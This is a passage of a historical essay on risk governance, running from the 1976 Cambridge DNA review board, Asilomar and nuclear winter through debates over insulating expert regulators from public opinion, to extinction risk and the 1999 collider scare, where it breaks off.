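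Sullivan instead chose residents from different neighbourhoods and backgrounds. They included an infectious disease doctor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, two former city councillors, and Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic sympathetic to Science for the People. None of them did biological research. Sullivan named nine people, eight of whom delivered the final report. Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, chaired the board. Because Sullivan picked the members himself, the board was not a mini-public like the later citizens' panels on AI.

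The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would (Cambridge Day, 2026). It could hire consultants, examine laboratory plans and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. Its members asked whether the research was safe for the city beyond reasonable doubt. They treated the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside their remit, narrowing the question as the scientists at Asilomar had.

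In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines with extra precautions. According to Dalton's *Harvard Crimson* report, *DNA, Eventually*, the most important precaution was to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory in all P3 experiments. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought this precaution was strict enough for the more dangerous P4 work. He and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board.

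The council then wrote the recommendations into law. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* describes how Vellucci first proposed a total ban, lost, filed an affidavit recording his objections, and then voted with everyone else. The ordinance banned P4 work and created a city biohazards committee. It also required the universities' safety committees to include laboratory technicians.

The law hindered local researchers. David Baltimore of MIT, an organiser of Asilomar, complained to his university that the city had forbidden experiments the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their new laboratory was ready. No known outbreak has come from recombinant DNA research anywhere, so there is no sign that Cambridge's additional rules prevented one.

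They did bring other benefits. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge partly because the city had already debated gene splicing, while neighbouring towns might be about to. The Genetics Institute, another young company, first tried Somerville, which had no rules. Some 200 residents turned up to question the plan, the city considered a ban, and the company eventually settled in Cambridge. Scheffler concludes that local regulation helped the industry by making its position predictable. That is plausible, but both companies also badly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and would probably have tolerated a lot to be there.

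The Cambridge case is good evidence that lay people can master a technical dispute well enough to reach a decision that scientists on both sides respect, but weaker evidence that city government is watchful. By 1979 the biohazards committee had lost so many members that it could not legally act, and Biogen's lawyers discovered that the council had accidentally repealed the DNA ordinance a year after passing it. Politicians also did not always say what they thought at public hearings. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled Vellucci telling him privately in 1982 that he wanted the company in Cambridge, but would "roast" him in public.

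### Two readings of Asilomar

Admirers of Asilomar credit the scientists with noticing a danger before anyone was hurt, halting valuable experiments, and then replacing the halt with workable rules. Berg said in 2007 that the organisers had overestimated the risks, but that caution was sensible when they had no data. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, after scientists had gathered more evidence.

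Critics see a profession protecting its freedom from outsiders. The historian Luis Campos, quoted in Clark's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (2025), describes this as one of three competing stories about the meeting. (In the third, the organisers needlessly frightened people and disrupted good science.) The critics can point to the guest list, the missing topics and the effect of the lawyers' warnings. Baltimore also told participants at the start that there was nobody else to turn to if they failed to agree, although they could have turned to Congress.

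The two readings are compatible, because people can restrain themselves sincerely and still prefer that nobody else regulate them. It is harder to say whether Asilomar kept legislators from getting involved. In the short run it drew their attention, and hearings, court cases and proposed laws followed in several states and in Washington. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy introduced a bill for a national commission to regulate the research, including work by companies. Biologists lobbied hard against it. Their case grew stronger that summer, when specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill in September, other bills failed in 1978, and Congress never regulated the technique.

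New evidence and lobbying therefore caused much of what critics attribute to the conference. Asilomar contributed by giving the NIH a set of rules early, which allowed opponents of the bills to argue that supervision already existed. Many of the scientists who wrote those rules also did the research, which created a risk of regulatory capture. The hazard turned out to be small. If it had been large, voters would have had little influence over the national rules, and no federal law would have restrained companies.

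The fiftieth anniversary in 2025 brought harsher assessments. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that scientific self-regulation secured autonomy for a while but bred distrust in the long run. Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of science policy, complained that Asilomar had taught scientists to treat physical risk as the main concern and themselves as its only proper judges. *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2025) summarises her example, in which genetically modified crops arrived in poorer countries, people there objected to patents and to the effects on farmers, and Western scientists dismissed their objections. Distrust has many sources, and neither critic can show that a more open meeting in 1975 would have prevented those disputes. But the disputes did concern questions that the organisers had excluded.

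Campos and others held an anniversary meeting at Asilomar that February and tried to correct these faults. They brought together about 300 people from 25 countries, including social scientists, artists and Indigenous organisations, and put biological weapons on the agenda. The participants produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only a tenth of them. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that the new meeting lost an advantage of the first, when the scientists promised to restrain themselves and the NIH could turn their promise into rules. The 2025 participants asked other people to act, which left a regulator with nothing to adopt. A small group of specialists with one narrow question can bind itself much more easily than a varied group with five broad ones, so some of the 1975 meeting's success probably depended on the exclusions its critics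 dislike.

### Nuclear winter reaches the public first

In 1975, reporters had to wait to publish until the biologists had agreed on a text. In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan announced that a nuclear war might freeze the Earth, nearly eight weeks before other scientists could read the calculations in a journal.

Sagan had worked on them with Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack. They argued that nuclear explosions would set fire to cities, and the fires would send up smoke full of soot. The black soot would absorb sunlight high in the atmosphere, leaving the ground below dark and cold. As the smoke warmed, it would rise, some of it above the clouds, where rain could not wash it out. Within a week or two it would spread around the hemisphere, and crops would die from cold and lack of light. For a war of several thousand megatons, the team calculated that temperatures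 in the interior of continents could fall to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons, a small part of the world's arsenals, might be enough if the bombs fell on cities.

Each step multiplies the uncertainty in the one before it. The amount of soot depends on how much of a city burns, how much of the burnt material becomes soot, and how much of that soot the rain removes in the first few days. The result is very sensitive to these guesses because direct sunlight falls off exponentially with the amount of smoke overhead. If a layer of smoke blocks 98% of the direct light, half as much smoke blocks about 86% and lets through seven times as much light.

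The team's climate model was also simple. It was one-dimensional, treating the atmosphere as a single column of air with no winds or oceans. Real oceans hold a great deal of heat, which would keep nearby land warmer.

Sagan's article, *Nuclear Winter* (1983), appeared on 30 October in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers. He argued that the superpowers had far more weapons than deterrence required, since the world had fewer than 3,000 cities of over 100,000 people. He presented the findings at a conference in Washington the next day. The paper reporting them came out in *Science* on 23 December, along with one in which a group of biologists warned that human extinction "cannot be excluded". Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile account, reports that the conference organisers had hired a public relations agency in April.

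Some scientists had already checked the work. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, says that almost 100 of them had discussed the findings at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that April. But the organisers had chosen those scientists, and anyone else who doubted the *Parade* article had to wait until Christmas to see how the numbers were calculated. It is difficult to see what Sagan gained by publishing in *Parade* first, since no decision about nuclear weapons depended on those eight weeks and the story would have been just as alarming in January.

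### The 1986 reappraisal

Other researchers soon repeated the calculation with better models. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, used a three-dimensional model that included winds, the warming effect of the oceans and the removal of smoke by rain. In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), they reported much milder and shorter cooling than in the original work, closer to autumn than to winter, and concluded that the most apocalyptic outcomes were now extremely improbable. They still expected serious harm, because a modest drop in temperature during the growing season can ruin a harvest. An international scientific committee had warned in 1985 that hunger after a nuclear war could kill more people than the explosions.

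This was an ordinary scientific correction, made within three years, but Sagan's publicity made it look like an exposure. In November 1986, Seitz (1986), in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, told readers of *The Wall Street Journal* that the theory was dead. He opened by quoting Sagan's rule about apocalyptic predictions. Seitz went further than Thompson and Schneider's results allowed, since the effects could be disastrous without causing extinction, but Sagan had given him an easy target by making the extreme version famous. The dispute never fully ended. Seitz (2016), in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, reprints a 2011 exchange in *Nature* with Alan Robock, a climate scientist who continues to defend the theory.

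### Did opinion or policy change?

The *Parade* article reached 10 million Americans and changed the debate about whether anyone could win a nuclear war, according to NTI's *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation*. Its effect on the debate is much harder to establish than its circulation, partly because Americans also saw *The Day After* that autumn. ABC broadcast the film, about a nuclear attack on Kansas, to around 100 million people on 20 November 1983, and Sagan took part in the televised discussion that followed. Despite the film's large audience, surveys before and after it found little change in Americans' views on nuclear policy. Most of them already believed that nuclear war would be terrible, and the film did not show which policy would prevent it.

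Particular viewers may have mattered more. President Reagan saw the film in October, before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. In a 1985 interview he mentioned nuclear winter as a reason nobody could win a nuclear war. But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, so neither remark shows that the publicity changed his mind.

Publicity did change what the government studied. The Pentagon sent Congress reports on nuclear winter, and Congress's own auditors published one in March 1986. Later that year the Forest Service, NASA and the Defense Department burned 600 acres of forest near Los Angeles to measure the smoke (Science Musings, 1986). Some of this work would have happened without *Parade*, but probably less of it and more slowly.

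There is little sign that the warning changed nuclear arsenals. Sagan wanted them cut to fewer than 1,000 weapons, a level he thought too small to cause a nuclear winter. The Pentagon accepted that the effect was possible but argued that it strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, which the administration already favoured. The world's stockpile kept growing until 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, said many years later that research on nuclear winter had encouraged him to seek disarmament. His recollection is the best evidence that the warning reached someone able to act on it, but he also had a failing economy and an expensive arms race to worry about, and he was not accountable to American voters.

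## The argument over insulated risk agencies, 1987–2011

In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a comparison of environmental problems. The public ranked hazardous waste sites first, above pesticides, acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer, as Kuran and Sunstein recount in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). The agency's own staff ranked the same problems by likely harm and put waste sites in the middle or lower. Congress had nevertheless made work on them one of the agency's largest programmes.

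These were ordinary hazards, far less severe than a nuclear winter, but over the next two decades lawyers, psychologists and political scientists used them to work out most of the general arguments for and against insulating experts from the public. Some thought the difference between the two lists showed that officials needed more protection from public opinion, while others thought the public had noticed something the experts left out.

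### Breyer's elite civil service

Stephen Breyer, a federal appeals judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, made the best-known proposal for insulation in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). One of his examples was a case he had heard about a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. After most of the clean-up, children could have eaten small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year without significant harm, though none were eating it because the site was a swamp. Burning the soil would have raised that to 245 days, at a cost of $9.3 million.

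Breyer said agencies suffered from tunnel vision, pursuing a single goal so far that the last tenth of the job cost far more than it was worth. He also complained that they chose hazards almost at random and spent very different sums to save a life. Joshua Stein, a lawyer who reviewed Breyer's book in 1995, reported its finding that many rules on cancer risks were pointless and owed more to public relations than to sound policy.

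The "vicious circle" of the title begins with public alarm. Congress responds with strict, detailed laws. Agencies then have to set exact limits on chemicals that scientists don't understand well, so they rely on cautious assumptions. The resulting rules look arbitrary, so people trust the agencies less, which makes the next scare worse.

Breyer proposed a small, prestigious corps of civil servants. Its members would spend their careers moving between the health and environmental agencies, Congress and the White House budget office, and so learn to compare risks that each agency handled separately. They would rank hazards across the whole government and shift money towards the worst. They would need enough authority to make the agencies comply and enough political insulation to resist brief public alarms. One of his models was France's Conseil d'État, a body of elite officials that advises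 the government and serves as the country's highest administrative court.

Breyer gave his experts real power over decisions, whereas Lippmann had wanted his intelligence bureaux only to gather facts. Breyer's proposal therefore needs a stronger justification. He argued that people come to trust institutions that do a difficult job well, and that more openness alone would not produce such trust. This argument from output legitimacy is reasonable for cancer, where a better ranking of risks should eventually mean fewer deaths. But ranking also requires a common scale, so somebody has to decide how a child's asthma compares with a pensioner's cancer or a ruined wetland, and experience in the budget office does not qualify anyone to settle that for everybody else.

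### How a scare grows

Breyer took public alarm mostly as given. Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, tried to explain where it comes from. They called the process an availability cascade, after the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind.

Suppose a newspaper reports that children living near a chemical dump have fallen ill. Readers now have a vivid example, so the danger seems greater, and a few of them say so. Their neighbours, who know nothing about chemicals, treat the worry as evidence and repeat it, which gives the next person more reason to believe it. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade. Other neighbours have doubts but keep quiet, or even join in, because they do not want to seem indifferent to sick children. This is a reputational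 cascade. With the doubters silent, nearly everything people hear points the same way, so examples come to mind even more easily and the process repeats with more people. None of this requires anyone to be stupid, since each person is either making reasonable use of what others appear to believe or protecting a reputation worth having.

Activists, companies, journalists and officials can all start a cascade deliberately, and Kuran and Sunstein call those who try "availability entrepreneurs". The label applies equally to Carl Sagan, for his article in *Parade*, and to the atomic scientists who campaigned in 1945. It does not imply that the person is dishonest or that the danger is imaginary.

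Their main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses followed. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and the local press began to report residents' health fears. In 1978 Lois Gibbs, a housewife who had read those reports, began taking a petition door to door. That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two to leave, which led other residents to ask why they should stay. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families.

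Evidence that the danger was smaller than people feared made little difference. In 1980 someone leaked a study that other scientists had not yet reviewed, which reported damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents, and *The New York Times* put it on the front page. A panel of experts appointed by Carey endorsed none of the reports of serious illness. In May residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Congress passed the Superfund law that year, with $1.6 billion for cleaning up waste sites over five years, and had allocated $13.6 billion by 1994. Kuran and Sunstein say it remains unproven that the site ever posed a significant risk to anyone, and cite an EPA study of 6,000 samples that found no contamination in the evacuated area.

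Love Canal fits Kuran and Sunstein's argument less neatly than they suggest. As they acknowledge, the EPA was already drafting a law on waste dumps before the story broke. In 2011 researchers at the state health department reported somewhat more premature births than expected among babies born in the area before the evacuation. The finding does not confirm the worst stories of 1978, but it makes "mass delusion", a term Kuran and Sunstein use for the results of such cascades, seem too confident. The residents also had a complaint that soil tests could not settle, because a company had buried poison and a public authority had let people build homes around it.

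Kuran and Sunstein conceded that availability campaigns often do good by drawing attention to long-neglected problems. Their reforms were meant to slow the government's response, not to silence campaigners. They proposed a body in Congress to oversee risk policy, cost-benefit analysis of new rules, scientific review, and a government website where anyone could look up the size of a risk. They also wanted civil servants to have more protection from sudden public demands. The website would help stop a cascade by giving people a source of information other than one another. Unlike the other reforms, it requires more public information and no insulation.

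### Paying to avoid a shock

A cascade makes a danger seem more likely than it is. Sunstein also argued, in *Probability Neglect* (2002), that when a bad outcome arouses strong emotions, people may focus on how bad it would be and pay little or no attention to how likely it is.

His best evidence came from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For some the outcome was losing $20. For others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Different people heard different probabilities. The median payments were:

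| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Someone who multiplied the loss by its probability would pay 20 cents to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $19.80 to avoid a 99% chance. People facing the cash loss offered close to these amounts, although they offered too much to avoid the 1% chance. For the shock, people offered $10 to avoid a 99% chance. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered $7, about 70 times as much.

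People would pay more to avoid losing the money when the chance was 99%, but more to avoid the shock when it was 1%. Standard theories of choice cannot easily explain this reversal, because they assume that people judge how bad an outcome is separately from how likely it is.

Sunstein then tested a case closer to real regulation, asking 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, raising the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 increased the average offer from about $71 to $194. When he described it as gruesome and intensely painful, the average rose from about $133 to $241. The gruesome description therefore weakened the effect of probability, as he had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clearer result was that the average offer came nowhere near rising tenfold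 when the risk did, even with the plain description.

Later work supports the insensitivity to probability better than it supports the role of emotion. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, found that the payment people demanded to accept a painful shock did not vary between a 1% and a 100% chance. But in another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 70% of participants preferred a kiss from a favourite film star to $50 when each was 1% likely, against 35% when each was certain. A 2018 replication with 7,218 people found 47% and 51%, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's database of replications lists it as a failure in the entry *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. The replication tested the kiss but not the shock, so it weakens the explanation for the figures in the table without contradicting the figures themselves.

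*Valuing Money and Things*, a 2010 paper by Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov, offers a simpler explanation. People can roughly multiply a sum of money by a probability because it is already a number, unlike a shock or most other things they worry about. If that is right, even calm people make the same mistake whenever an outcome has no price, and officials may too. Presenting the odds better would then help more than removing the public from the decision.

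Sunstein preferred insulation. He argued that elected politicians have strong reasons to respond to excessive fear, so legislatures should delegate more decisions to specialists in the executive branch who can judge whether a risk is real. He admired the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that weighs the costs and benefits of proposed rules, and later ran it from 2009 to 2012. But he thought government should sometimes pay to calm even a baseless fear, because fear is unpleasant and changes how people behave. He also accepted that a democracy may overrule its specialists when its values justify doing so, writing that governments should respond to "people's reflective values, not to their blunders".

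### Mistakes or values

It is hard to tell values from mistakes. Paul Slovic, a psychologist in Oregon, had been working on this problem since the 1970s and summarised the results in *Science* in 1987. He and his colleagues had asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power first, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League's members ranked them 22nd.

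The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year, while the other groups' rankings did not. When asked to estimate deaths in an average year, the students and League members gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all 30 items. They expected it to kill few people in an ordinary year but a great many in a disastrous one.

Slovic found that people's ratings of hazards depended on a group of qualities that tended to go together, which he called "dread". A hazard scored high if people felt they could not control it, had not chosen it, or thought that some would bear the danger while others enjoyed the benefits. It also scored higher if it could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. A second group of qualities concerned how new and poorly understood the hazard was. On this view, an accident may matter for what it reveals as well as for the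 people it kills. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it suggested that the operators did not understand their reactor.

Slovic concluded that lay people and experts each had something to teach the other. In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of Slovic's collected work, Sunstein concluded instead that sensible policy would follow the statistical evidence and not ordinary people. He granted that people reasonably care about fairness and suffering. But he doubted that such concerns explained most of their disagreements with experts, since people often do not know the facts, and neglect probabilities when they do.

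One set of experiments he cites partly supports both men. Researchers told people about either a risk from nuclear waste or an identical risk from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally from the ground. People found the waste much more threatening, an effect nearly as large as that of a 4,000-fold difference in the actual risk. Slovic could fairly reply that somebody made the waste and imposed it on the neighbours, which is a good reason to be angrier about it. But the participants also reported feeling in greater danger, and since unfairness does not make radiation more harmful, a sound moral judgement seems to have distorted their judgement of the facts.

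Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thought this happened all the time and followed a pattern. In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) accused Sunstein of treating the public as an "irrational weigher" who tries to add up costs and benefits but gets the sum wrong. They proposed a "cultural evaluator" instead, whose values shape their beliefs about risk. People who dislike inequality and distrust commerce readily believe that industry is dangerous, while people who prize individual enterprise resist that belief because it would justify restricting business. Unlike availability alone, the theory can explain why the same news report alarms one neighbour but not another. It can also explain why experts disagree.

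If Kahan and his colleagues were right, handing decisions to cost-benefit analysts would correct mistakes but also take away the public's influence over what kind of society the rules promote. Kahan (2008) applied the same argument to emotion, which he thought reflected people's values as well as their failures to calculate.

In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that this "cultural cognition" was just another form of limited rationality. He argued that people pick up beliefs from those around them and tend to believe facts that suit their moral commitments, but that neither habit makes the beliefs true. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered that worldviews shape the judgements of experts too, and that no one committed to democracy could dismiss popular perceptions as errors.

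Sunstein had the stronger argument on questions of fact, since whether a chemical causes cancer at a given dose does not depend on anyone's political views. But Kahan and Slovic were right that a decision to permit the chemical also depends on who benefits and who had a choice, and that an agency counting only deaths has implicitly answered those questions. In practice, people seldom separate these questions from the factual ones. A resident who says that a dump is dangerous may mean that it causes cancer, that nobody asked her permission, or both, and an agency can find out which only by talking to her.

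Kahan himself may have made the best argument for Sunstein's side. In a 2005 post on the law blog Balkinization, he suggested that the dry language of costs and benefits helps a divided country avoid fighting over whose way of life the law endorses. Two people who detest each other's values might both accept a rule justified only as a way to save lives at a reasonable price. This defence of insulation rests on keeping the peace, so it would hold even if experts were no better than anyone else at judging risk.

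According to his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2016), the exchange led Kahan to test whether more careful reasoning would settle such disputes. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a table of invented figures showed whether a skin cream worked, and told others that it showed whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers read the skin cream table more accurately. On guns, the same skill mostly helped when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed most. The participants were members of the public, not specialists working in their own field, so the result does not show that an expert agency would do the same. But it suggests that careful thought does not guarantee freedom from bias, which is a problem for any argument for insulation that relies on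 experts thinking more carefully.

### Reasons for letting the public in

Showing that experts have biases does not show that public participation would help. Daniel Fiorino, an official at the EPA, gave three arguments for public participation in a 1990 article on citizens and environmental risk. The normative argument is that people have a right to take part in decisions that affect them, whether or not this improves the decisions. The substantive argument is that lay judgements of risk can be as sound as those of experts, because residents and workers notice things that specialists miss. The instrumental argument is that people are more likely to accept a decision they helped make, which makes it easier to carry out.

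Officials have to do different things depending on which argument they accept. An official who wants only acceptance may be satisfied with a hearing that changes nothing, but citizens who realize this will trust her less. Anyone who believes the normative argument has to give citizens some real power. Fiorino therefore judged public hearings, surveys, ballot initiatives, negotiations over rules and citizens' review panels by whether ordinary people took part directly, shared in the decision, discussed it face to face over time, and did so on fairly equal terms with officials. Hearings do poorly by these standards. The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, which spent four months questioning biologists in 1976, does well on most of them, though the city council made the final decision.

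In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, proposed combining expert analysis with public deliberation. Its report, *Understanding Risk*, objected to the usual practice of having scientists finish an assessment before officials explain it to the public, because by then the scientists have already decided which harms to count and whose exposure to measure. The council wanted analysis and deliberation to alternate. The people affected would first help choose the questions to study. Scientists would then investigate, and the participants would discuss the results, which might lead to further research. The report gave equal weight to doing the science correctly and to answering the questions people needed answered.

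The council's deliberative method might have helped at Love Canal, where the health department gave residents sheets of figures without explaining them, and one mother burst into tears and asked whether she was going to die. Sunstein treats the episode as evidence that people ignore probabilities, but it is at least as good evidence that officials explained them badly. Still, deliberation takes months, and the participants are often the angriest people or those paid to attend. It also requires officials who are willing to accept conclusions they didn't expect.

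### Capture and quiet politics

Breyer and Sunstein worried mainly about pressure from frightened voters. Industry also puts pressure on regulators, and does so when voters have stopped paying attention. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries commonly acquire regulation for their own benefit. A rule that costs each household a dollar may be worth millions to a few firms, so the firms hire lawyers and the households do nothing. The other usual routes to capture are the agency's dependence on the firms for information and staff who hope to work for them one day.

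From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission, which the McMahon Act had created, had to promote the new civilian nuclear industry and also regulate its safety. Critics complained that promotion came first, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the two jobs to different agencies. The National Institutes of Health had a similar conflict after Asilomar, when it funded gene-splicing research and also wrote the rules for it.

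In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business is most likely to win when an issue has low salience, meaning that it weighs little with people when they vote. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted, under governments of both the left and the right. Few voters cared about takeovers, so politicians had little to gain from learning the subject and deferred to the managers, who knew it well. Much of the work on the rules took place in informal committees where business was well represented. Executive pay, by contrast, made voters angry, which gave politicians a reason to defy the managers.

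A risk agency that escapes public attention works under just those conditions, so insulation from voters may leave it more exposed to industry. In 2011 the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours stronger regulation, counted the outsiders who had attended meetings over the previous decade at the office that Sunstein admired. About 65% represented regulated industries and about 12% public interest groups. It's hard to believe that this imbalance made no difference, although the office would meet anyone who asked, and attending a meeting is not the same as getting one's way.

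Culpepper's cases were about control of companies, where managers and shareholders wanted different things and nobody's life was at stake, so they are indirect evidence about safety. Breyer's corps would also be harder to capture than an ordinary regulator because it would deal with many industries instead of one. Protected budgets and limits on its staff's later employment would make capture harder still. High salience doesn't ensure good policy either, as Love Canal shows. It gives politicians a reason to resist business but doesn't help them judge which risks deserve the money.

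### From toxic waste to extinction

None of these writers was thinking mainly about extinction, and their arguments fare very differently when applied to it.

Breyer's argument is weakened the most when applied to extinction risks. He expected his officials to earn trust through visible results, which an agency for extinction risks could not offer. Its staff also could not correct their methods against outcomes, as epidemiologists do when they compare estimates of cancer risk with what happens to exposed workers. Officials might still be good at ranking the failures that could lead to extinction, such as laboratory leaks, because those do happen. But their skill would become less relevant with each further step from a leak to extinction.

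The theory of cascades also works differently for extinction risks, because people judge danger by the examples they remember, and nobody remembers an extinction. The theory therefore implies that the public will usually neglect the risk, at least until films or news stories supply an image of it. Sunstein described this kind of neglect too, noting that people buy less flood insurance when there has been no recent flood and treat many small risks as if they were zero. In one study he cites, 90% of people who were told that their chance of dying on a single car trip was 0.00000025, or one in four million, said they would not wear a seatbelt. That is understandable for one trip, but over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, the chance comes to about 1%. Sunstein thought governments should take such risks more seriously than individuals do, because a chance that one person can sensibly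 ignore adds up across a whole population.

For neglected dangers, Sunstein himself advised showing people vivid images of the worst that could happen, which is more or less what Sagan did. The psychology Sunstein used to justify insulating officials from public fear thus also gives a reason for campaigns to create public fear of real dangers, but it doesn't explain how to tell which dangers are real.

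Experts may also be susceptible to cascades. Kuran and Sunstein note that a cascade can stay within a small group, such as activists who share a cause. Suppose one respected researcher publishes a rough guess at the chance of extinction, and ten colleagues adjust theirs towards it. Outsiders then see eleven experts in agreement, though only one has done much independent thinking. In most sciences an experiment would eventually expose a bad guess, but nothing would expose this one. That is one reason to let people outside the group examine its reasoning, as later critics of existential risk studies demanded.

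Probability neglect is harder to apply, because ignoring a probability is a mistake only when someone can assign one. Sunstein accepted that when nobody can, it may be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Extinction from a new technology often looks like such a case. But maximin gives no guidance if both choices could end in catastrophe. Banning research on a deadly virus would prevent one kind of accident but might also prevent the discovery of a vaccine. Even a rough estimate of the odds still matters, because a risk of one in a hundred deserves a very different response from a risk of one in a billion. A public or a president who reacts only to the word "extinction" will treat the two risks the same.

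Slovic's findings apply more directly. The qualities that made his subjects dread a hazard included global catastrophe, danger to future generations and lack of choice. Extinction has all three to the highest degree, but an expert who counts average deaths per year leaves them out. Lay people would have a strong case for giving extinction more weight than its expected deaths suggest, though their dread is not evidence of how likely it is.

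Fiorino's three arguments divide in much the same way. The normative argument becomes stronger, since extinction would affect everybody, but the substantive one becomes weaker because it relies, like Dewey's, on everyday experience. The instrumental argument, that participation makes people more likely to accept a decision, depends a good deal on the cultural conflicts Kahan describes. People may not yet have taken sides on a technology that most of them have never heard of. Publicity could divide them politically before many understand it, and more facts might not bring them to agree afterwards.

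Culpepper's argument needs the least adjustment to apply to existential risk. A technology that could end humanity is likely to be technical, commercially valuable and, until something goes wrong, of little interest to voters. An agency regulating it would need its developers' knowledge, and few voters would be watching what the agency gave those developers in return.

All of this work on waste, cancer and nuclear power also assumed that talking about a hazard does not make it physically worse. For example, news coverage of a buried drum of waste does not make it leak faster. The nearest exception was *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), in which Sunstein observed that terrorists deliberately exploit people's neglect of the odds. Publicity about terrorism spreads the fear that attackers want, and publicity about a dangerous virus could also tell them what to make.

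## When disclosure is itself a danger: colliders, bird flu and mirror life, 1999–2026

Publicity can give hostile readers ideas, and it can also make experts less honest, because they may stop admitting what they do not know when the public is reading. Physics offers a test of the effect on honesty, because physicists have assessed whether their own work might destroy the world both in secret and in a public report.

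### Two reports on the end of the world

In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, which might heat the neighbouring air enough for fusion to spread around the planet. The reaction could spread only if it produced energy faster than the hot air lost it, mainly as radiation from electrons.

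Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming that the nuclei reacted about as often as their size allowed. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but at more than 100 billion degrees they were only about 1.6 times the gains. Heating a large enough ball of air to that temperature, with a radius of more than 50 metres, would take over a thousand tonnes of fissile material, compared with about six kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb.

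The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they admitted a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they called more work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and the experimental evidence was poor.

The public case began in 1999 at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine for smashing gold nuclei together. After *Scientific American* described it, a reader wrote to ask whether it might make a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collisions might produce strangelets, lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. He added that strangelets would not be dangerous. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster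 Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, doubts that this comforted a worried reader. On 18 July *The Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", and Brookhaven received emails, calls and letters from all over the world (Physics World, *Newspaper heightens collider fears*).

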